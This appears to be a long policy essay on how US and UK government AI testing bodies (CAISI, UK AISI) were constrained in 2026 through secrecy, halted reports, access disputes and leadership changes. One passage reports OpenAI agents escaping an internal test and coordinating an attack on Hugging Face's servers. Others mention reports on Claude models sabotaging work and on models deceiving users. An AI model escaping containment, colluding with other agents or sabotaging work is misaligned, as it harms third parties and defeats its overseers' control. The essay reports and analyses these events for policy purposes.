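NIST's notice of 5 May 2026 about CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI stayed online for less than a week. By the afternoon of 11 May its address led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). NIST had said on the page that government scientists would check the companies' new models for cyberattack vulnerabilities, risks of military misuse and national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The page also contained the only known total of CAISI's evaluations.

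Nobody has publicly explained the removal. It did not cancel the agreements. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, still counted all three companies among CAISI's partners in June. Copies of the text survive, so the removal hid little. The episode would mean little on its own, but other withdrawals followed.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but called off the ceremony at the last minute. CSIS compared the final order with a leaked draft and found one notable change, which cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

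Section 3 of the order matters most to testers. It requires several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A separate voluntary framework lets a developer ask whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and then help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The section ends by ruling out any interpretation that would create a compulsory licence.

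The classified process covers only hacking, so the order provides no basis for classifying results on biology or on whether a model deceives its users. The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency do the main work, and NIST's director has a consulting role through the commerce secretary.

One sentence in the order may give the director of the NSA, which gathers signals intelligence, control over what testers share. The agencies are to assess models, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the order then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), this lets the director decide when sharing is appropriate. It could also mean that the director decides which models are above the threshold, which is perhaps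 the more natural reading because the White House text uses the verb "determine" for the threshold. Either way, the sentence concerns developers and researchers, and nothing in the order provides for telling the public.

The public had no right to see results even before the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about testing either. CAISI had published when it chose to, so officials could stop publication without changing any rule.

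### The halt to CAISI's publications

Within a week, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. Officials had become more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. Sources expected CAISI to keep testing models for the government, although some officials thought the order gave its work to a new group.

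The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Other articles from that week add little support because they rely on the same newspaper. For example, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites the Journal's sources. Better support came five months later, when the Associated Press report carried by ABC News stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

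No written instruction is public, so the exact scope and duration of the pause are uncertain. CAISI still published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so officials may have exempted Chinese models or given that report special approval. The Journal described a pause while the order was being implemented, and the order's main deadlines passed at the start of August.

### Restrictions without published results

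On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department's export control bureau gave the company ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Access to both models stopped worldwide. This account comes from *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit against the government. According to the complaint, officials had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model. Bloomberg described the measure as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign.

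In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let selected organisations use Mythos again. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes him as saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The bureau lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted.

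The government is not known to have published a test result in support of any of these decisions. Lutnick's statement looks a little like an attestation, since he publicly vouched for something readers could not inspect, but he gave no standard for "appropriate" and named no test. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had strengthened its filters during those two weeks or officials had changed their minds about the same filters. Customers learned that the government had dropped its objection to Fable 5, but not whether it was safe to use.

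Banning a product without explanation can be quicker than publishing evidence against it, and speed may have mattered in June, but that excuse weakens once the emergency is over. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the administration's approach that month as a "shadow AI policy", made through individual interventions without clear rules.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that agencies had completed the voluntary framework on time, but the official would not say what it contained. The official told reporters that some material might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

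The next day officials went through the finished text with invited companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the text, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. During the 30-day review, which involves officials from several parts of the administration, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close as possible to the version planned for release. Testing a near-final model would make the findings more relevant to the version the public gets, but leave less time to act on them.

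Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that officials did not let even the invited companies scan or photograph the final document, so the companies have to work partly from memory. Its sources also said the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. In October, the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but it is unclear whether the public would see those reports.

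The framework's confidentiality terms would be its most useful part for anyone hoping to rely on what a government tester says. Under the executive order, access should be subject to "appropriate" rules on use and nondisclosure. Those rules might allow or forbid officials to tell the public that a developer's claim is false.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws, called GOLD EAGLE. It said it was not seeking classified tests or thresholds. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and argued in its *Memorandum of Points and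 Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the records would lose much of their value as each new model passed through the secret review.

The government produced 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the revelation as "very" partial. Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September, and on 30 October the government refused to release anything it had found under the narrower terms. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

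The government's letter included an index of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them.

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

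Under the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 1 protects national security information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes secret, and Exemption 5 protects internal advice. The government used Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, because it had derived the lists of partners from the companies' customer lists. It cited the draft order as its record of the framework's legal authority, so its explanation of that authority also remains secret.

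The claim under Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. That exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, and the letter warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework later, which American rules have long allowed under certain conditions, or the August remark may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

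Protect Democracy's suit concerns the rules for reviewing models, and within the Commerce Department it names the export bureau, not NIST. A victory would therefore not necessarily make any test results public.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has not published a full argument for withholding either the framework or CAISI's findings. Semafor asked the White House why it was keeping the framework private and got no reply. The Journal's report mentions fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a careful official could build a strong case for secrecy on those fears.

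Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into the control systems of a power station, which no public model can do. If CAISI publishes this, criminals learn which model to seek access to, and foreign intelligence services learn which company to steal from. Rival developers learn that the ability is achievable, which may lead them to spend heavily on reproducing it. Publishing detailed scores would be worse, because an attacker could use them to decide which steps to give the model and which to do without it.

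The tests can also contain secrets. A realistic hacking task may use a flaw that the NSA knows about and the software's owner does not. Publishing the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous could help a developer stay just below it, and publishing the tasks would let developers train models on the answers.

Timing is another reason for secrecy. A hospital may need weeks to update its computers, and an attacker has to find only one that nobody has updated. Officials can never withdraw a finding they published too early, whereas holding it back leaves them free to publish it next month.

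These points mostly support withholding particular results, but there is also an argument for withholding all of them. If CAISI published its reassuring results and withheld only the alarming ones, people would learn to read a missing report as a sign of danger. CAISI would have to withhold some harmless findings as well to conceal the dangerous ones.

### Replies to it

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of this. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about the reported halt. He called the NSA's expertise critical and acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology, poison the data used to train models or attack systems with malicious prompts. But he still asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

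Budd's main reason was that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also valued CAISI's reports on Chinese models because they publicly compared them with American ones and warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's. This is a good argument for publishing research and comparisons with foreign models, but a weaker one for publishing findings as a check on American developers, whom Budd treats mainly as CAISI's partners.

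A stronger objection is that attackers already knew much of what CAISI might have told them. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and UK AISI then published the model's success rates on simulated networks. Criminals could already tell from these which model to go after. CAISI might have added something, particularly from classified tests, but one more summary would have done much less harm than the power station example suggests.

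Detailed accounts of AI hacking have appeared without government help. In July OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. The two groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated, about 700 of which joined the attack. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy, and argues that outside researchers cannot tell whether the official review tests for such behaviour. The comparison is partly fair, but OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, whereas CAISI may find abilities that nobody has yet used.

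Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping the test results secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it private "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach, according to Fortune (2026). These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their shared objection to secret rules carries some weight.

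Secrecy could also reduce testing. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they did not know what it involved. If that happened, the government and any trusted partners it hoped to protect would know less about those companies' models.

### Which findings the case covers

The case for secrecy is convincing for some kinds of finding and weak for others, depending on how much an attacker or rival would gain from publication.

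| Finding | What publication could give away | Does the case cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak or an unrepaired software flaw | A ready-made attack | Yes, until somebody fixes it |
| Classified test tasks and the exact threshold | The government's own secrets, or a way to pass the test | Yes, while the tests are in use |
| Detailed hacking scores for an unreleased model | A guide to what is worth stealing or copying | Usually, until release |
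| A general verdict on the hacking ability of a model on sale | Little that a skilled customer could not discover | Rarely |
| A tendency to deceive users or sabotage research | Very little, if the report omits the test materials | Rarely |
| The dates of a test and the type of access | Almost nothing | No |
| Whether a redacted passage agrees with the public summary | Almost nothing, if the statement gives no details | No |

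There is good reason to withhold biological methods for much longer than hacking methods, even though the order's classified tests do not cover biology, because a company can repair a software flaw after someone finds it but nobody can quickly repair the human body. Disclosing that a model's biological safeguards failed is less dangerous than disclosing the attack that defeated them, although it could still encourage someone to look for such an attack.

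A missing report could hint at a dangerous finding, but that does not justify withholding everything. CAISI could announce the dates and type of access for every test, whatever the outcome, without revealing anything about the results. It could also publish a short verdict on each model after a fixed delay. It might still have to withhold a verdict if a finding were unusually dangerous, and readers might notice, but by then defenders would have had some time to respond.

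A two-month pause while agencies decided who should check reports for sensitive material would have been reasonable. The order allowed 60 days for setting up the tests and the framework. By November CAISI had gone much longer without any known report on an American model. Even if all the arguments above are right, it could still disclose, for example, how many days it had with Mythos 5.

### The memorandum and the US-first request

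UK AISI was not subject to Washington's publication policy, and it continued to report on American models after June. It could do so because American companies gave it their models, though the two governments' formal agreement did not guarantee that they would.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, signed that agreement, a memorandum of understanding, on 1 April 2024. Under it, the two countries' institutes planned to work towards a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, share information about the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and explore staff exchanges. As announced, the memorandum included no promise that either institute would get access to unreleased models from the other country, and such memoranda are not normally legally binding. The joint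 reports of 2024 followed from it, and the institutes were still working together on Kimi K3 in July 2026.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. No document is public, but according to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. The official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

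The aim has some logic, because a model that can find software flaws will find them in American hospitals and banks, and an American government might well want to repair those before more people have the model. But UK AISI is a government tester in an allied country, not a customer, and had already handled several such models. The risk of a leak from London was real but probably small. Delay also had a downside for the United States, because the British testers had been finding weaknesses in American developers' safeguards that the developers could then repair.

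The claim that this had always been the policy is also doubtful. Anthropic's June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already contained UK AISI's results, even though CAISI seems to have tested the models late. Another American agency may have tested them first. If not, the official was describing a preference that Washington had not previously enforced.

#### What the companies did

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to comply. When the company announced Mythos 5.1, which it had already withheld from UK AISI, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. Washington's wishes are enough to explain why Anthropic withheld it, which makes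 it less likely that the company was punishing UK AISI for its report on the July incident.

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. Neither company explained its decisions to reporters.

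OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. On 28 September, four days after the news of the request, UK AISI published its harsh findings on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. The report shows that the request had not stopped all British testing of new American models, or stopped UK AISI from publishing what it found. OpenAI did not necessarily defy Washington, though, because it may have handed over the model before the White House made its request, or after American testers had finished.

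The request had no known legal force. But after the ninety-minute directive in June, Anthropic would probably take even a polite request from the White House seriously.

#### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the British government early access. In the version that The Straits Times published, Reuters attributed the news to The Telegraph and had no immediate comment from the administration or the companies. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK".

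Kanishka Narayan's October statement about retaining early access gives the report some official support, but he named a Google model as under test, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither government has published the terms of the reversal, so it is not known whether American testers still go first or whether Britain promised anything in return.

### Testing other countries' products

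The most important companies that UK AISI examines are American, and the events of September showed that it needs their government's tolerance as well as their consent. Even if British law required these companies to give UK AISI access, it could not easily protect them from their own government if Washington told them to refuse.

This dependence makes the risk of losing access more serious. Suppose that after a critical report each of two developers has a 5% chance of cutting off the institute. The chance of losing both is one in 400 if they decide separately, but one in 20 if an office in Washington decides for both. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why British officials might worry more about offending the White House than about offending any one company. They might, for example, delay a report before a trade negotiation, and readers would have no way to know. There is no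 public evidence that they have done this, and publishing the GPT-6 Astra findings in the same week as the dispute counts somewhat against it.

Testing in America first could leave little time for British tests, even if relations are friendly. Under the executive order, the American government may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. UK AISI could start work at the same time as those partners if Britain counted as one, but otherwise it might not get the model until the day of public release. Axios' sources did not know whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners.

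Late access is still useful for a product on general sale, because UK AISI can test it like any other customer and publish what it finds. But Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so British testers could not buy access. The American testers who might have examined it had reportedly been told not to publish.

CAISI has more trouble with American developers than with foreign ones, because it can download most of the Chinese models it tests. Cairncross reportedly helped stop CAISI's reports, and his White House office reportedly asked companies to keep models from UK AISI. The office also signed the letter refusing to release the framework. An American reader who wants an independent account of an American model may therefore have to rely on UK AISI, which can provide one before the model's release only if Washington does not object.

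## Political independence from ministers and from developers

Readers who cannot check a finding need to know who could have changed or withheld it. For a government institute, the obvious candidates are its own government and the companies whose models it tests. Being independent of one does not make the institute independent of the other. A minister may prefer a mild report on a company's products when seeking its investment, or a harsh one when quarrelling with it.

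How much ministers or developers can interfere with an institute depends largely on its legal basis, how its leaders get and lose their jobs, where its money comes from, and who controls what it publishes.

| | Independent of its government if | Independent of developers if |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Only the legislature can close it or change its tasks | It can demand models and documents |
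| Appointments | Nobody can dismiss its head over an unwelcome finding | Its staff have no stake in the companies they test |
| Money | Its superiors cannot cut its budget to punish it | None comes from the companies it tests |
| Publication | It can publish without a minister's permission | Companies can point out errors and secrets, but cannot block a finding |

Neither institute passes the whole test, and few public bodies would. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026 compares CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency is part of a government department and the president chooses its head, yet people generally believe its ratings. Anyone with enough money could check them by crashing the same model of car. Outsiders can't repeat an institute's tests on an unreleased AI model in this way, so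 the institute's independence matters more.

### Ministers can reshape both institutes

Neither institute has a statute of its own. Ministers created both and have since changed their names and tasks by announcement. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American centre and changed its direction without needing a vote in Congress. When he announced the change, he complained that the government had used national security as a pretext for regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

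UK AISI is part of a government department, which exposes it to political pressure. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they had cut bias from its scope altogether.

Elected ministers can properly choose a public laboratory's priorities. But a minister who can stop the laboratory from testing a subject never has to suppress a finding about it, because the laboratory won't produce one.

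Both institutes are in a weak legal position with developers because neither can demand a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 call for legal powers was partly a call for independence from developers.

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove him, and observers attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

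The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to Mitchell, the department said Burns was still going through onboarding when it selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

The political background makes the Post's account more plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The Commerce Department praised Fall's scientific leadership but did not explain what it had learned about Burns in those few days.

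Removing Burns prevented a director who had just left Anthropic from judging his former colleagues' work, but he could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic instead. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic rather than to the industry, since Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. Whatever the motive, every later director knows that they too could be removed within a week.

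Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months. An official quoted by Axios said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

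Ro Khanna's August letter to Lutnick, published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, is inconsistent about Fall's departure. It says he resigned, but later cites public reports that the White House ousted both him and Burns. Khanna asked for the justification by 1 September, and no reply is publicly known. On the available evidence, Burns's removal looks political, while the department's description of Fall's departure may have been accurate.

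Raman's position has one advantage for the centre, since he has reason to protect NIST's long reputation for careful measurement. But he has a whole agency to run, and an acting head is badly placed to fight the White House over a report.

### Reporting to the White House

White House officials may have been helping to run CAISI since about the time Burns left. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre six months earlier. The source was an unnamed senior Commerce Department official. If the account is right, Cairncross was one of CAISI's managers, rather than an outsider, when he helped to stop its reports in June.

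Senator Budd's (2026) letter about the halt fits this account. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI.

Under the October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. In November two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

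The arrangement is hard to examine because it is informal. A formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could ask to see, but a telephone call asking someone to hold back a paragraph might leave no record.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about dangers ranging from hacking to biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who would serve the public.

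Others argued that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because an independent technical body may still do very little good if nobody listens to it. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, according to Transformer.

Both sides may be right, because an adviser benefits from being close to the person who decides, while a public witness must be able to say publicly what that person would rather leave unsaid. If the move gave CAISI's staff more influence over the response to the next emergency, Americans might be safer without learning anything more about the models.

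The evidence for the critics' two fears is uneven. The June halt shows that the White House can silence the centre. Nobody has published evidence that an official altered one of the centre's findings, and experienced scientists might well resign or talk to reporters if one tried. The halt also had a security rationale, so it does not by itself show deference to industry.

The White House also lacks a single, settled view on AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and says an adviser, Ryan Baasch, is continuing the work of the departed AI czar, David Sacks. In July Transformer reported that Bessent had pressed for Anthropic's models to become available again while Baasch pushed for industry-friendly terms. If testers report to the White House, officials on different sides could quote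 only the parts of a result that suit them.

### The dismissal of the cyber director

Cairncross lost his post in November. Stephen Miller, a senior aide to the president, had reportedly pushed for his departure, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). ABC News, in *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026), cites a source close to the White House who said that Trump's team had fired him. The outages halted flights nationwide and disrupted the NSA's classified network. Neither account connects his dismissal to CAISI.

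His departure has had no visible effect on the centre. It is not known to have published a new assessment of an American model since. The October plan named Kratsios as well as Cairncross, so one of its two White House managers is still there.

The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director. Days later DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would run the office while Davies sought Senate confirmation. Trump had also made Clayton AI czar in October. If the reporting line planned then is still in place, some of CAISI's senior staff may now answer to the head of the intelligence agencies. Clayton has no obvious reason to be lenient with AI companies, but intelligence agencies do not exist to publish findings. He did, however,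 once chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose main work is making companies disclose information.

Democrats will control the Senate from January, and senators could ask Davies under oath at her confirmation hearing whether she would let CAISI publish.

### UK AISI's ties to Downing Street

No known British case resembles Burns's removal. UK AISI's staff are civil servants. The law requires departments to hire them on merit, and ministers cannot normally dismiss individual staff. But the institute's leaders are close to the centre of government.

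When Transformer described the institute in July 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The prime minister therefore hears about test results from somebody who understands them, but Leung's two jobs can conflict. An adviser helps the government's AI policy succeed, and that policy includes attracting the companies whose models her colleagues attack in tests. Even if she never softens a report, she might have to decide which job comes first.

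Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. Although he came from an intelligence agency, the institute published its report on sabotage by named Claude models that November and its first Trends Report in December. His background presumably helped the institute work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

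Henry de Zoete, who was the institute's director by September 2026, had advised Rishi Sunak on AI in Downing Street. The institute has since published a severely critical report on an OpenAI model, in the same week as a diplomatic dispute over access to American models. This is some evidence that a political background doesn't necessarily make a director timid, though British ministers may have had no objection to the report.

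Transformer treats these connections as a strength. It finds that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI and feeds its work into regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States would benefit from having the British institute's abilities. Being close to power evidently does not have to stop an institute from speaking publicly. But in Britain, timely publication depends on the prime minister's restraint, since no rule would stop a less tolerant prime minister from asking the adviser to delay a report.

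### Staff who come from the companies and return to them

Both institutes recruit from the companies they test. Leung worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. CAISI's staff include people with experience at frontier companies, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank.

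People who have trained AI models know where to look for faults and can tell when a company's explanation is weak. An institute with no staff from the industry would be more independent, but developers could mislead it much more easily.

Governments can partly manage financial conflicts of interest. When Britain appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in AI companies, the government said he would sell his holdings in firms that built foundation models. American ethics rules can require officials to give up shares in companies they deal with. Mahmood lists this requirement among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join the government, so it also deters some potential CAISI recruits.

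Officials who sell their shares in AI companies may still hope to work for one later. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 soon after leaving. Sunak, the British institute's founder, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Neither move suggests that they favoured a company while in office, but a tester who hopes for a similar job has a mild incentive to appeal to the companies. That need not mean being lenient, because a company that wants its weaknesses found will hire the person who found them.

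A waiting period before staff can join a company whose models they have tested would reduce the problem. It would also make the jobs less attractive, and they already pay far less than jobs in the industry. A published register of senior staff's past employers and remaining financial interests would deter fewer recruits and let readers judge the staff's independence for themselves.

### Who pays the institutes

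Both institutes are publicly funded, and their superiors control much of the money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that NIST's leaders can largely decide how to divide about 70% of the agency's main research account of roughly $1.1 billion. IFP uses this estimate to show how NIST's leaders could give CAISI more money. The same discretion would let them give it less after an awkward report, without a vote in Congress.

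IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a charitable foundation to help NIST. Companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects, including at CAISI, while Congress continued to fund the core work. IFP likes the flexibility this would provide, and a small centre could use the help. But if a developer paid for the fellowship of someone who tested its models, readers would be right to discount the results. The foundation could avoid this by refusing money for CAISI from any company whose models the centre examines.

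OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company may sincerely want a competent examiner, and may also prefer a friendly federal office to fifty state regulators. The money would come from taxpayers, which is much better for CAISI's independence than a gift from a developer.

The Alignment Project, a UK AISI fund for alignment research, has had Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers since it began in July 2025. Its grants go to researchers outside the institute and do not pay for tests, but the institute still has a funding partner whose products it attacks in tests.

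### Britain's agreements with the developers

The department that houses UK AISI also seeks partnerships with the companies the institute tests. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, and another with OpenAI in July. The government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind in December.

Each of these agreements mixes economic aims with safety. Anthropic's covers the use of its models in public services. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British data centres and the use of its technology in areas such as education and justice. It also agreed to share more technical information with the institute. Google DeepMind planned an automated laboratory in Britain and early access to its scientific tools for British researchers, and separately agreed to do safety research with UK AISI. The memoranda are not legally binding.

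Suppose that in the week before a minister is due to announce a company's new data centre, the institute finds that the company's filters fail. The minister has an obvious reason to want the report delayed by a month. Officials might delay it themselves because they guess that the minister would want this, and there would then be no instruction for anyone to discover.

Defenders can reply that the same agreements help the institute get information, and that a government about to use a company's models in schools and courts has an interest in testing them honestly. They can also point out that UK AISI has published severe findings about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since the agreements with those companies, and that none of these reports appears to have been softened for trade reasons.

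UK AISI tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3, but it is not known to have published a report mainly about a named Google model. The most likely explanation is that Google has usually not named outside testers even in its own documents, and may also withhold consent for UK AISI to publish. But a reader cannot rule out that the government's wider relationship with the company played a part. The institute could settle the matter by saying whether it had proposed such a report and, if so, who declined it.

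### Who can stop a report

In the United States, CAISI is plainly not independent of the government. The White House could stop its reports, and apparently did so without a public order. CAISI's independence from developers is less clear. Mahmood wrote in March 2026 that it had non-disclosure agreements with leading companies, including OpenAI and xAI. These predate the agreements announced in May 2026, and their terms are not public. They may protect only genuine secrets or give a company a say over every finding.

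UK AISI publishes more, including a long account of its own mistakes that few press offices would have released. But ministers still control what becomes public. If Andy Burnham had kept the institute's November letter private, readers would probably not have known it existed.

### The American bills

Two American proposals would give CAISI a basis in law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9363, would establish the centre by amending a 2020 statute on AI research. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with support from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

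Roll Call (2026) reports that the bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, restoring the initials CAISI. Transformer reports that the bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to its own agency within the department. Some members of the committee have considered moving it to other departments, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

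The other proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is much broader and still a discussion draft. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it for comment on 4 June. The whole draft is not known to have been introduced. In July, however, they introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

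The draft would write CAISI into law within the Commerce Department, as FedScoop reports, but outside NIST. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them, and CAISI would license the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors, rather than CAISI, might then attest to what companies withhold. As in accounting, the weakness is that the audited company pays its auditor. Much would depend on whether CAISI was willing to revoke a licence.

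### What a statute could fix

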